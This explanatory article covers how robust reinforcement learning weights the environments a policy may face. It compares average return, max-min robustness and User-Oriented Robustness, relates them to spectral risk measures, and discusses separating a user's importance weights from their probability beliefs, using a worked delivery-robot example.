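# Learning how much a user cares about each environment in which a reinforcement learning policy will run

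## What does it mean to weight environments, and why does the choice matter?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The situation then changes, and the program receives a number called the reward, which the task's designer has defined so that higher is better. The rule for picking actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts, mostly in a simulator, to collect as much reward as possible. A policy's return is the total reward it collects in one run, averaged over chance events.

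A trained policy seldom runs in exactly the conditions it learned in. Floors differ in friction, loads in weight, motors in strength, and a walking pattern that does well on one floor can fail on the next. You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe this variation with an environment parameter $p$. A value of $p$ comes up at random when a run begins and stays the same until the run ends. Each value is one environment, and the environment distribution gives how often each occurs in use. The return of policy $\pi$ in environment $p$ is then

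$$J(\pi,p)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\cdots\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}$ is the average over chance events when $\pi$ runs in $p$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. One policy's returns in all the environments, set side by side, are its return profile.

A single policy usually cannot have the best return in every environment, because it cannot see $p$. A walking robot with a friction sensor could walk fast on dry ground and slowly on ice, and You and colleagues point out that a visible $p$ can become part of the state. They study the case where $p$ is hidden. A robot that cannot tell ice from wet asphalt has to use the same speed on both, and that speed will be wrong for one of them. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*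 (2026), a policy optimized across widely different dynamics may also favor actions that are safe over the whole range, and so move cautiously even on the standard robot, where caution is unnecessary.

### Three ways to score the same policies

Suppose a walking robot delivers parcels. The ground is dry in 70% of its runs, wet in 25% and icy in 5%. Its developer has trained a fast policy (A), a medium-speed policy (B) and a slow policy (C). The returns below are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

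| Policy | Dry (0.70) | Wet (0.25) | Icy (0.05) | Average return | Equal weights | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 10 | **78.5** | 53.3 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 40 | 75.5 | **63.3** | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 55 | 59.75 | 58.3 | **55** |

The usual score is the average return, in which each environment counts as often as it occurs:

$$\bar J(\pi)=\sum_i P(p_i)\,J(\pi,p_i)$$

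For A this is 0.70 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × 10 = 78.5, the highest of the three. Over a thousand runs, A scores 7,000 more than B on dry ground, 2,500 less on wet ground and 1,500 less on ice, which leaves it 3,000 ahead, or 3 per run. The total includes A's poor results on ice, but only 50 of the thousand runs are on ice.

Max-min robustness goes to the other extreme and judges a policy only by its return in its worst environment. The best policy is the one that attains

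$$\max_{\pi}\min_{p}J(\pi,p)$$

and here that is C, with 55 on ice against 40 for B and 10 for A. Frequencies have dropped out of the formula altogether: C would still come out best if the robot met ice once in ten thousand runs. You and colleagues make this their main complaint against max-min training. In many applications, they argue, the worst case is extremely rare, and a score that looks at nothing else is too conservative for most of the people who will use the policy.

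Between these lie all the scores that one gets by attaching a number to each named environment. Call these numbers fixed weights, written $w_i$. None is negative and they sum to 1, and the score of a policy is

$$V_w(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,J(\pi,p_i)$$

A fixed weight sets how much one unit of return in an environment counts. Equal weights of one third make B the best policy, at 63.3. Weights equal to the environments' frequencies give the average return, so a developer who maximizes the average has also chosen weights, even if nobody discussed them. Putting all the weight on ice makes C best. Max-min also picks C, but the two agree here because ice happens to be the worst ground for all three policies. Max-min scores a policy by its return in whichever environment it handles worst. User-Oriented Robustness, the measure that You and colleagues propose, also weights environments by how badly the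 policy does in them rather than by name.

If the weight on ice rises from zero while dry and wet keep their 70 to 25 ratio, A is the best policy until ice reaches about 0.14, B is best from there to about 0.54, and C is best above that. A user who knows only that their ice weight is between 0.2 and 0.5 can therefore still pick the best of the three. A user whose weight is near 0.14 needs to know it more precisely, although A and B are nearly equally good for that user.

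The frequencies are the right weights if the reward covers everything the user cares about, since the returns then fully measure how well each run went. If the reward leaves something out, an environment's importance to the user can differ from its frequency. For example, suppose the robot's reward counts parcels and minutes. The firm that runs the robot may also care about the customer who finds it lying on its side in an icy street, which the reward doesn't reflect.

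### What training for one score does to the other

The developer in the robot example only had to choose among finished policies, but in practice the score also shapes training. The standard way to train for the average is domain randomization, in which the simulator draws a new environment for each run and training maximizes the mean return over the draws. Training for the worst case means training the policy against an adversary, or an inner search, that looks for the environment in which the policy does worst.

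*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) compares domain randomization with M2TD3, a max-min method, on eleven simulated control problems in which body mass, friction and sometimes a third quantity vary. A score of 0 matches ordinary training in the default environment alone, and in the worst-case comparison a score of 1 matches M2TD3. Domain randomization scored 0.7 in the worst case, below M2TD3's 1.0, but on average return it scored 1.21 and M2TD3 scored 0.45. M2TD3's 0.45 combines eight problems in which it beat ordinary training on average return and three in which it did worse. M2TD3 had the better worst case in nine of the eleven problems, and domain randomization had the better average in eight.

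The score a developer trains for therefore does affect the return profile. But the same tables suggest that some of what looks like a trade-off between caution and average return is merely weak training. Zouitine and colleagues' method trains a separate policy for each bad environment it finds, combines them, and uses a policy trained by domain randomization in situations that none of them has covered. It scored 1.88 in the worst case and 3.01 on average, beating both rivals on both measures, though it did poorly on the two problems with a four-legged "ant". In the robot example, a fourth policy with returns of 92, 72 and 56 would beat A, B and C on every kind of ground, so nobody would need weights to choose it. Weights are needed only when no single policy does best in every environment.

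The results of You and colleagues are just as mixed. They compared domain randomization with EPOpt, which trains on the worst few runs in each batch. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, domain randomization with a bell-shaped distribution of environments averaged 1,993 and EPOpt averaged 1,455. In the worst tenth of runs, EPOpt scored 664 and domain randomization 593. This is the expected trade-off between average and worst-case performance, but results in the worst tenth varied by several hundred points between random seeds, so EPOpt's 71-point lead may be noise. On Half Cheetah, EPOpt did better on both measures.

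A developer who sets the range from which the simulator draws its environments is also setting weights. For example, *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with vibration in vehicle drivetrains, defines the objective as the average return over a family of simulated systems. The distribution over that family determines which variations the controller will be robust to. A wider distribution covers larger errors in the simulator, but makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative. You et al. ran domain randomization twice, once drawing environments uniformly and once from a bell curve, and tested both versions on environments drawn from a bell curve. The version trained on the bell curve had a clearly higher average on Reacher (19.28 against 16.47), and a higher one on Hopper and Ant. On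 the other three tasks, the two versions were within about two percent of each other.

Average-case training remains a common default in work from 2025 and 2026, with reservations. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained three well-known algorithms on 18 simulated tasks at five breadths of randomization. Randomization could help all three, but broader randomization did not reliably help more, even when only the broader range included the test environments. The comparison was made entirely in simulation and used the best training run for each setting. There is now some theory for linear systems with quadratic costs, a textbook class of control problems. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves that a particular algorithm lowers the average cost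 over a sample of uncertain systems at every iteration without losing stability.

Max-min training has the worse reputation. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *ADARL*, say that its nested search for a worst case requires a lot of computation and produces overly conservative policies. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) criticizes both max-min training and domain randomization as too conservative. Both papers propose alternatives, so their criticism may be too harsh. The broadest comparison is *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 kinds and degrees of disturbance. The robust group led by 10.3 points on a normalized scale under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the most severe, and both groups got worse as disturbances grew. This result doesn't show whether it is better to train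 for the average or the worst case, because the robust group includes methods of both kinds. It also depends on a choice of weights, since the overall score averages results across the disturbances within each task and then counts all tasks equally.

Two results suggest that the weights used in training need not match the weights used to judge the policy. In *Fast and Robust* (2025), a method that steers training toward hard environments matched the best average return of plain average-case training in fewer steps, by a factor of 2.4 on one robot-arm task and 1.3 on a lunar-landing game. So extra weight on hard cases during training can serve a user who cares only about the average. In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026), a controller planned its pushes of a T-shaped block by simulating several environments at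 once. Planning for the worst of these environments generally gave the worst results, and planning for the best of them gave the best results or close to it. The suggested explanation is that the way of combining environments also changes how easily the search finds a good plan. This was a single task, however, and the controller planned its moves afresh instead of following a trained policy. From here on, "weights" means the ones by which a user judges the finished policy, and a developer may use different ones in training.

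### Who supplies the weights, and when

The user is the person or organization that the policy runs for and that its results affect. In the delivery robot example, the user is the firm that delivers the parcels. The developer trains the policy, owns the simulator and can estimate the return of any policy in any environment. The user and the developer may be the same person. When they are different people, neither can pick the right policy alone, because the choice depends on both the developer's return estimates and the user's preferences.

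Weights can enter as early as the training objective. Training then produces one policy fitted to those weights, so correcting a mistake in them means training again. Robust reinforcement learning involves a similar choice. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study disturbed sensor readings rather than varying environments. In their field, a single weight balances ordinary performance against robustness, and developers typically choose it by trying a range of values and keep it fixed throughout training. They propose setting a floor for the worst-case return and letting the training procedure adjust the weight until the policy meets the floor. In the robot example, a floor of 35 would rule out A and leave B with the best average, while a floor of 50 would leave only C. A user may find a floor easier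 to name than a weight, but someone still has to supply the number.

The developer can also train several policies first and use the weights to choose among them at the end, as in the table. This requires more training, but a second user with other priorities can choose from the same set.

The last opportunity comes after release, when the user has seen the policy at work or has changed their mind. *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2023) describes a procedure that keeps a small set of policies and, when the user's weights change, starts the next round of training from one of them. Those weights apply to reward functions, such as speed and energy use, so the method carries over to environments only by analogy. The experiments also used simple grid worlds.

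Someone has to supply the weights, at whichever point they enter. You and colleagues assume that the user can state the preference, in the simplest case as a single number. The manager of the delivery firm could probably say that a robot stuck on ice is a serious matter, that late parcels on a dry day are a nuisance, and that policy C is absurdly slow. The manager is much less likely to know whether the weight on ice is 0.10 or 0.20, and in the table that difference decides between A and B. Research on learning rewards from people starts from the same problem. *CRED* (2026), for instance, treats the weights on the features of a robot's behavior as unknown and infers them from a person's choices between pairs of movements. Those weights describe what makes a movement good, not how much an icy street should count against a dry one. The developer of the delivery robot similarly needs to get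 weights for the environments from a user who knows what matters but can't put numbers on it.

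## Does the user care which environment it is, or how badly the policy does there?

The manager of the delivery firm may worry about ice itself, because pedestrians slip there too and a robot lying across the pavement is a hazard to them. A fixed weight on ice expresses that concern. But the manager may instead worry about ice only because the robot is bad at it, and would worry just as much about gravel if the robot were bad at gravel. A fixed weight can't express this, because it stays on ice however well or badly the policy does there.

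You et al. designed User-Oriented Robustness (UOR) for a user who worries about the environments where the policy does badly, whichever they are. UOR sorts the environments from the policy's worst to its best and gives each position in that order a weight, called a rank weight. In the simplest version, the user supplies only one number, the robustness degree $k$.

### From a rank to a weight

For a policy $\pi$ and an environment $p$, the ranking function $h$ gives the share of runs that take place in environments where the policy does no better than in $p$:

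$$h(\pi,p)=\int P(p')\,\mathbf{1}\left[J(\pi,p')\le J(\pi,p)\right]dp'$$

Here $P$ is the environment distribution, and the bracketed term equals 1 where the inequality holds and 0 elsewhere. (The paper prints $p$ in place of the first $p'$, evidently by mistake.) For policy A, the fast one, $h$ is 0.05 on ice, 0.30 on wet ground and 1 on dry ground.

A preference function $W$ then turns the rank into a weight. You and colleagues require that $W$ is never negative and never increases, so that a run in a worse environment counts at least as much as a run in a better one. The UOR of a policy is

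$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\int P(p)\,J(\pi,p)\,W(h(\pi,p))\,dp$$

and the version with a single number uses

$$W(x)=(k+1)(1-x)^k$$

With $k=0$, $W$ equals 1 everywhere and UOR is the average return. With $k=1$, $W$ falls linearly from 2 at the worst rank to 0 at the best. As $k$ grows, the weight concentrates on the worst ranks, and in the limit UOR becomes max-min robustness.

These formulas suit a continuous range of environments. With only three kinds of ground they go wrong: dry ground has rank 1 for policy A, $W(1)$ is 0 for every $k$ above zero, and 70% of the runs would drop out of the score. The training algorithm of You and colleagues avoids this by giving each environment a stretch of ranks as long as its frequency. For A, ice takes the ranks from 0 to 0.05, wet ground those from 0.05 to 0.30, and dry ground the rest. An environment's weight is the area under $W$ over its stretch. If $M$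 is the total frequency of the worse environments and $m$ is the frequency of this one, that area is

$$w=(1-M)^{k+1}-(1-M-m)^{k+1}$$

For $k=1$, ice gets $1-0.95^2=0.0975$, wet ground gets $0.95^2-0.70^2=0.4125$, and dry ground gets $0.70^2=0.49$. The next table lists the corresponding numbers for the other values of $k$ in the experiments.

| $k$ | Weight on ice | Weight on wet | Weight on dry | A | B | C |
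|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | **78.5** | 75.5 | 59.75 |
| 1 | 0.0975 | 0.4125 | 0.49 | 69.8 | **72.0** | 59.5 |
| 5 | 0.265 | 0.617 | 0.118 | 50.3 | **63.2** | 58.7 |
| 21 | 0.676 | 0.323 | 0.0004 | 26.2 | 49.7 | **56.6** |

A is the best policy for $k$ below about 0.55, B for $k$ between about 0.55 and 9.3, and C for higher $k$. All managers whose $k$ is between 1 and 9 should therefore get the same robot.

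When $k$ is a whole number, the weight on ice in the table is the chance that ice turns up at least once in $k+1$ random draws of the ground. UOR is thus the average return if someone drew $k+1$ environments at random before each run and put the policy in the worst one. Unlike max-min robustness, UOR takes account of rarity, since an environment's weight can't exceed $k+1$ times its frequency. If the robot met ice once in ten thousand runs, ice would have a weight of about 0.002 at $k=21$.

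### Training a policy for a given k

You and colleagues give two training algorithms. The distribution-based algorithm is for a developer who knows how often each environment occurs. It works as follows:

1. Before training, cut the range of environments into small blocks, pick one environment to stand for each block, and compute how often the environment falls in that block.
2. Run the current policy in every chosen environment and estimate its return there.
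3. Sort the blocks from the lowest return to the highest.
4. Starting from the lowest, give each block the area under $W$ over its stretch of ranks, and add up weight times return. The sum estimates the policy's UOR.
5. Adjust the policy to raise that sum, and go back to step 2.

Because step 3 happens in every round, the weights change as the policy changes. If training improves the robot on ice until wet ground becomes its weak point, wet ground automatically gets the largest weight.

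Smaller blocks make the estimate more accurate but add work. Under smoothness assumptions, You et al. prove that the final policy's UOR is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible if the blocks are small enough, and that the number of blocks grows as $1/\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of quantities that vary. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of blocks by four when friction and density vary, and by about a thousand when ten quantities vary. The proof assumes that step 5 can find a nearly optimal policy for the estimated score, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Another theorem covers the case where the developer's environment distribution is slightly wrong.

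The distribution-free algorithm is for a developer who can only observe which environments turn up. It collects runs in clusters and averages the returns within each cluster, because the return from one run is a poor estimate of the expected return in its environment. It then sorts the clusters by their averages and gives each an equal range of ranks. The remaining steps are the same.

The method works only if the environment changes slowly from run to run, which the proof assumes. Suppose each cluster held 20 runs of policy A, of which one was on ice, five on wet ground and 14 on dry. Every cluster would average 78.5, so sorting the clusters would make no difference and the estimated UOR would be 78.5 for every $k$. The method could work for a robot in a town where ice covers every street for days, but not for one that crosses from a sunny street to a frozen one between deliveries. The work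 per round needed for the guarantee also grows quickly, as $1/\varepsilon^{2d+4}$, so with two varying quantities, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the work by 256.

### What the experiments found

You et al. tested both algorithms on six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with six random seeds for each task. The robot's density and the friction vary in five of the tasks, and two body dimensions vary in the sixth, a robot arm called Reacher. Each test used 100 environments drawn from a bell curve. They compared the algorithms with EPOpt, the two versions of domain randomization, and Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization (MRPO), which builds on EPOpt and trains for the average and the worst case together.

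The table compares the distribution-based algorithm with whichever rival did best. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation over the seeds. The columns for $k=21$ give the average return in the worst tenth of runs, which the experimenters used to approximate UOR at that $k$.

| Task | $k=0$, UOR | $k=0$, best rival | $k=1$, UOR | $k=1$, best rival | $k=21$, UOR | $k=21$, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
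| Reacher | 20.0 ± 1.1 | 19.3 ± 1.2 | 14.4 ± 0.9 | 12.6 ± 0.6 | 3.8 ± 0.9 | −0.1 ± 1.8 |
| Hopper | 2007 ± 379 | 1993 ± 159 | 1942 ± 349 | 1578 ± 334 | 824 ± 583 | 678 ± 641 |
| Half Cheetah | 2910 ± 135 | 2652 ± 125 | 3067 ± 169 | 2665 ± 148 | 2497 ± 405 | 2523 ± 196 |
| Humanoid | 104.5 ± 18.7 | 99.8 ± 6.9 | 95.6 ± 17.6 | 89.5 ± 5.7 | 35.5 ± 8.0 | 34.9 ± 5.7 |
| Ant | 3393 ± 241 | 2475 ± 86 | 3212 ± 187 | 2307 ± 193 | 3132 ± 119 | 2192 ± 154 |
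| Walker 2d | 1403 ± 235 | 1268 ± 548 | 1373 ± 567 | 1368 ± 519 | 624 ± 284 | 515 ± 419 |

At $k=1$ the distribution-based algorithm has the highest score in all six tasks. Its leads on Ant, Half Cheetah and Reacher are large compared with the spread between seeds. Its lead on Hopper is about one standard deviation, its lead on Humanoid is smaller than that, and its 5-point lead on Walker 2d is negligible compared with a spread of more than 500. At $k=21$, MRPO does slightly better on Half Cheetah. You et al. write that the distribution-free algorithm also beats the rivals at $k=1$, but in their table it scores 1268 on Walker 2d, below MRPO's 1368. On Hopper, the distribution-free algorithm averaged 452 in the worst tenth of runs, below three of the four rivals.

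The results for $k=0$ suggest that much of the lead comes from something other than weighting the environments by rank. At $k=0$ the distribution-based algorithm maximizes the average return, just as domain randomization does, so the preference function can't give it an advantage. But on Ant it scored 3393, while domain randomization with the same bell curve scored 2475. That gap of 918 is almost as large as the 954 between the same two methods at $k=1$. One possible cause is the amount of training. The competing methods had 50,000 runs each, while UOR's 1,000 rounds of at least 100 blocks add up to 100,000 runs or more. Another may be that EPOpt and MRPO trained on uniformly drawn environments, although the tests used a bell curve. The Half Cheetah and Hopper results also point to other causes, because the UOR policies are ahead at most combinations of friction and density. They seem to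 have improved nearly everywhere, whereas the weights alone would only raise returns in bad conditions at the expense of returns in good ones.

The MRPO figures are also odd. For the same policies in the same environments, a score that gives more weight to environments where a policy does worse can't exceed the plain average. According to the appendix, the rival policies are the same under every measure, yet MRPO rises from 1268 at $k=0$ to 1368 at $k=1$ on Walker 2d, and slightly on Ant and Half Cheetah. Separate draws of test environments might account for the small rises, but a rise of 100 is harder to explain. This is another reason not to conclude much from the near tie on Walker 2d.

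The most direct test of $k$ used Half Cheetah. You et al. trained policies with $k$ at 0, 1, 5 and 21, then compared each policy's runs in ten groups, sorted from worst to best. Each increase in $k$ helped the worst groups most and the best groups least. So raising $k$ does favor the bad runs, at least in this task.

The experimenters chose the values of $k$ themselves, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports a user study. The experiments show that a developer who already has a $k$ can train a policy for it. Finding out a particular person's $k$ is a separate problem, for which research on risk attitudes offers some methods.

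### UOR as a spectral risk measure

You and colleagues present UOR as a new measure for reinforcement learning, but finance has had the formula for two decades. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, studied investors who average the possible outcomes of an investment after sorting them from worst to best, with extra weight on the bad ones. The result is a spectral risk measure:

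$$\rho_\phi(Z)=\int_0^1 q_Z(u)\,\phi(u)\,du$$

Here $Z$ is the uncertain outcome and $q_Z(u)$ is its quantile, the value that $Z$ stays at or below with probability $u$. The spectrum $\phi$ is a weight function that is never negative, never increases and has a total area of 1. In the appendix to their paper, You and colleagues rewrite UOR in this form, with $W$ as the spectrum and the returns across environments as the outcomes. Their one-number family also has an older name, the "dual power" spectrum. Moghimi and Ku (2025) list it in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* as $\alpha(1-u)^{\alpha-1}$, which is $W$ with $\alpha=k+1$.

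The best-known member of the family is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Its spectrum is $1/\alpha$ up to rank $\alpha$ and zero beyond. For the delivery robot with $\alpha=0.3$, CVaR covers all the icy and wet runs, and is 51.7 for A, 65.0 for B and 59.2 for C.

CVaR is easy to explain to a user, but it's a crude description of caution. The CFA Institute's *Are Spectral Risk Measures Respectable Enough* (2014) objects that CVaR weights all outcomes inside the tail equally, as if a cautious person stopped being cautious there, and that the user still has to choose the tail's size. CVaR also ignores every outcome outside the tail. If a better motor raised B's return on dry ground from 80 to 120, its CVaR would stay at 65.0, while its UOR at $k=1$ would rise by 19.6. Moghimi and Ku call this defect "blindness to success" and give it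 as a reason to optimize the wider family.

CVaR and UOR are nevertheless closely related. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) cites Kusuoka's result that any spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs with different values of $\alpha$. For UOR, the average $\alpha$ is $2/(k+2)$, which is two-thirds for $k=1$ and 0.087 for $k=21$. The worst tenth of runs can therefore roughly approximate UOR with $k=21$, though half of UOR's weight then falls on the worst 3% of environments.

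These measures can apply to different kinds of uncertainty. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) separates an inner risk measure, for chance when the dynamics are known, from an outer one, for uncertainty about the dynamics. In those terms, UOR's inner measure is a plain average and its outer measure uses rank weights. Policy B returns an average of 40 on ice, and UOR would be the same whether every icy run returned 40 or half returned 80 and half returned nothing. A manager who dreads the runs that return nothing also needs an inner measure that gives bad runs extra weight.

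Much of the reinforcement learning research on spectral measures concerns that inner kind of risk, so its results carry over to environments only by analogy. Moghimi and Ku rewrite a spectral measure as the average of a curved function of the return that gives bad runs extra weight. The right curve depends on the spread of returns under the current policy, so their algorithm alternates between computing the curve and training the policy on it. On a simulated trading task with a CVaR objective, their method had a higher average return than a rival method that applies CVaR afresh at every step, and did about as well in the worst fifth of runs. UOR resembles their method in one respect, since both rank the returns of whole runs.

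Other researchers optimize CVaR across tasks or environments, which relates directly to UOR. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) studies policies that adapt to a new task after brief experience of it, and maximizes the expected return over the tasks with the lowest returns. A plain CVaR method learns only from the worst tasks it has sampled and wastes the remaining data, so the paper's method finds the harder tasks and samples them more often. UOR with a small $k$ wastes less data because nearly every environment keeps some weight, but at $k=21$ the 90% of environments where the policy does best share less than 10% of the weight.

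Deciding which environments are hard also takes time, since the distribution-based algorithm has to run the policy in every block before each update. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, use a second model to predict where the policy will do badly, and train mostly there. They point out that an update can change which of two environments is harder, so a prediction made for the old policy may pick the wrong ones. Their bound on the error from this delay grows in proportion to the size of the update. A model that predicts one update ahead replaces that term with its own prediction error and a term that grows with the square of the update's size. UOR would have the same problem if a developer reused old ranks to save time.

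### What each kind of weight leaves out

We can't tell from policies A, B and C whether the manager weights environments by rank or by name. Ice is the worst ground for all three, and wet ground is never better than dry, so rank weights with $k=1$ give the same scores as fixed weights of 0.0975, 0.4125 and 0.49. The difference only appears between policies that do worst on different ground. Suppose the robot works in a town where half its runs are on gravel and half on ice, and the developer offers three new policies.

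| Policy | Gravel (0.5) | Ice (0.5) | UOR, $k=1$ | Fixed weights, 0.3 gravel and 0.7 ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80 | 40 | 50 | 52 |
| E | 40 | 80 | 50 | **68** |
| F | 55 | 55 | **55** | 55 |

D and E have equal UOR for every $k$ and every permitted $W$, because UOR depends only on how often each level of return occurs, and both policies return 40 in half their runs and 80 in the other half. A manager who cares about icy pavements in particular prefers E, and no choice of rank weights can represent that preference.

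A manager who wants protection in the environment where the robot does worst may prefer F, but no fixed weights rank F first. Under any fixed weights, the scores of D and E add up to 120, so at least one of them scores 60 or more and beats F's 55. UOR ranks F first for any $k$ above about 0.4.

Rank weights also can't express a special concern for the environment where the policy already does best. Since $W$ never increases, the best environment's weight can't exceed its frequency. Suppose the original robot's firm has promised fast delivery on dry days, and so would put a weight of 0.90 on dry ground, 0.08 on wet and 0.02 on ice. A policy with returns of 95, 40 and 10 on dry, wet and icy ground would beat A by 88.9 to 86.0. With rank weights, A beats that policy for every $k$, because dry ground's weight never exceeds 0.70.

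Another limitation is that a rank records only the order of the returns. As long as ice remains policy A's worst ground, it has the same weight whether A returns 10 there or 59. If a manager would stop worrying about ice once the robot scored 35 there, a floor on the return would express that preference better than any $k$. UOR also doesn't cover the opening example of You and colleagues, in which some computer-game players like to attack and others prefer to defend. Those preferences are about how the policy behaves, and a player could have them even in an environment that never changed.

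The questions a developer needs to ask to learn the weights depend on the kind of weight. Asking how much the user cares about ice gets a stable answer only if the user has fixed weights. Under rank weights with $k=1$, the original robot's weight on ice is 0.0975 for a policy that does worst on ice and 0.0025 for one that does worst on dry ground and best on ice, even though the user's attitude is the same. The user's choices among policies like D, E and F are more informative. A clear preference for E over D suggests that the user cares about ice itself. Indifference between D and E, combined with a preference for F, fits rank weights, but it would also fit a manager who regards a return of 40 as unacceptable.

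Many users probably have both concerns, and UOR can accommodate both. The developer could count ice as 20% of the runs when it makes up 5%, and then apply rank weights with the user's $k$. You et al. don't test this. It would require a second number from the manager, and the 20% would combine how often ice occurs with how much it matters.

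## Can importance be told apart from probability?

Suppose the manager of the delivery firm chooses policy B over policy A, even though A has the better average return. The manager may think that trouble on an icy street matters far more than a late parcel, or may believe that the streets freeze more often than they do. Both explanations fit the choice of B, and both might fit every later choice between policies.

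To see why, write $q_i$ for how often the user believes environment $i$ occurs. Write $m_i$ for its importance, meaning how much one unit of return there matters to the user. The user's value for a policy, and the fixed weight on each environment, are then

$$\sum_i q_i\,m_i\,J(\pi,p_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_i=\frac{q_i\,m_i}{\sum_j q_j\,m_j}$$

Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. It shrinks or stretches every policy's score by the same factor, so it leaves their order alone. Only the product of $q_i$ and $m_i$ affects which policy the user prefers. Here are two managers with different opinions and the same weights:

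| | Dry | Wet | Icy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager, believed frequency | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| First manager, importance | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Second manager, believed frequency | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Second manager, importance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed weights of both | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The first manager thinks ice is rare but disastrous, and the second thinks it is common but ordinary. Both score policy A at 64.8, B at 68.4 and C at 58.8, and they would agree on any other policy. A developer therefore couldn't tell the two managers apart by asking them to compare pairs of policies, however many pairs they compared.

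There are many more than two explanations. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows that one can replace a person's probabilities with any others, as long as none is zero, and cancel the change by multiplying each importance by the old probability divided by the new one. So a theorist could describe both managers as believing that the three kinds of ground are equally common. Baccelli writes about decision theory, which has "states of nature" instead of environments, but the algebra is the same.

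### A bet on an operation

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. It troubles them because they had hoped to measure beliefs by watching people bet. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices obey certain consistency rules, one can work out a single set of probabilities from those choices. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, point out that the probabilities are unique only by convention. The theorist assumes that a given outcome is worth the same in every state, which Savage's rules don't imply.

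The best-known example comes from Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her, and someone tries to learn how likely he thinks she is to survive by letting him bet on the result. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through several ways her death might change what money is worth to him.

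In the version closest to the delivery robot, Mr. Smith thinks the two results are equally likely, but he would enjoy every dollar half as much if she died. His bets obey all of Savage's rules, yet they imply that he gives the operation a two-in-three chance of success. In a second version, her death would devastate him so much that money would mean nothing to him, so he bets as if he were certain that she will live. A manager who gives ice no weight could likewise have either of two reasons. The firm might think that its streets never freeze, or it might have an insurer that pays for whatever happens when they do.

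Sometimes the bets do reveal the problem. In a third version, Mr. Smith would become more cautious about money if his wife died, so that a sum $x$ would be worth only $\sqrt{x}$ to him. For a prize of 100 dollars, he would rather bet on an event that happens only if she survives, and to which he gives one chance in ten, than on her death, to which he gives one chance in two. For a prize of 9 dollars, he would rather bet on her death. An observer can tell from this inconsistency that something other than belief affects his choices, but can't work out his beliefs. When importance is a plain multiplier, as for the two managers, the bets don't show even this inconsistency.

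### Remedies

According to Baccelli, Savage replied that the example describes the outcomes wrongly. Fifty dollars for a widower and fifty dollars for a man whose wife has recovered are different outcomes, and one should list them separately. Baccelli objects that the theory then requires people to rank impossible options, such as one that results in "fifty dollars and she has recovered" even if she dies.

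The corresponding remedy in reinforcement learning is to put what makes ice special into the reward, for example by penalizing the robot each time it falls where someone could trip over it. The frequencies can then serve as the weights. This is good practice where it works, but the developer needs to know how large to make the penalty. The manager's choices between policies reveal only the penalty multiplied by how often the manager expects such falls.

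Another approach, which Jacques Drèze began in 1961, studies people who can influence the events they bet on, such as an archer betting on his own shots. Baccelli objects that it doesn't help with Mr. Smith, who can't affect the operation. For the same reason, it doesn't help with a manager, who can't control the frost.

*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) offers the most useful remedy for a developer. It adds a second set of preferences, which the person would have if the states had certain stated probabilities, and requires them to be consistent with the person's actual preferences. For the robot, the developer might ask, "If dry, wet and icy ground each made up a third of the runs, which policy would you want?" The first manager's scores would then be 70 for A, 130 for B and 150 for C, and the second's would be 53.3, 63.3 and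 58.3. The first would therefore ask for C and the second for B, even though the two managers would make the same choice in every ordinary comparison.

According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, however, the method depends on an arbitrary choice of the stated probabilities and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer, whereas an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does. In that system the person also compares outcomes across states, such as a return of 60 on ice with a return of 60 on dry ground. Nobody can face such a choice, because the ground is either icy or dry. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences of this kind, which people can't act on.

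In practice, the developer has to rely on what the manager says and trust that the manager has assumed the stated frequencies. A manager who can't imagine a town with ice on a third of its runs may answer with the real town in mind. The developer can check for this by repeating the question with different frequencies, which should not change the importance implied by the answers.

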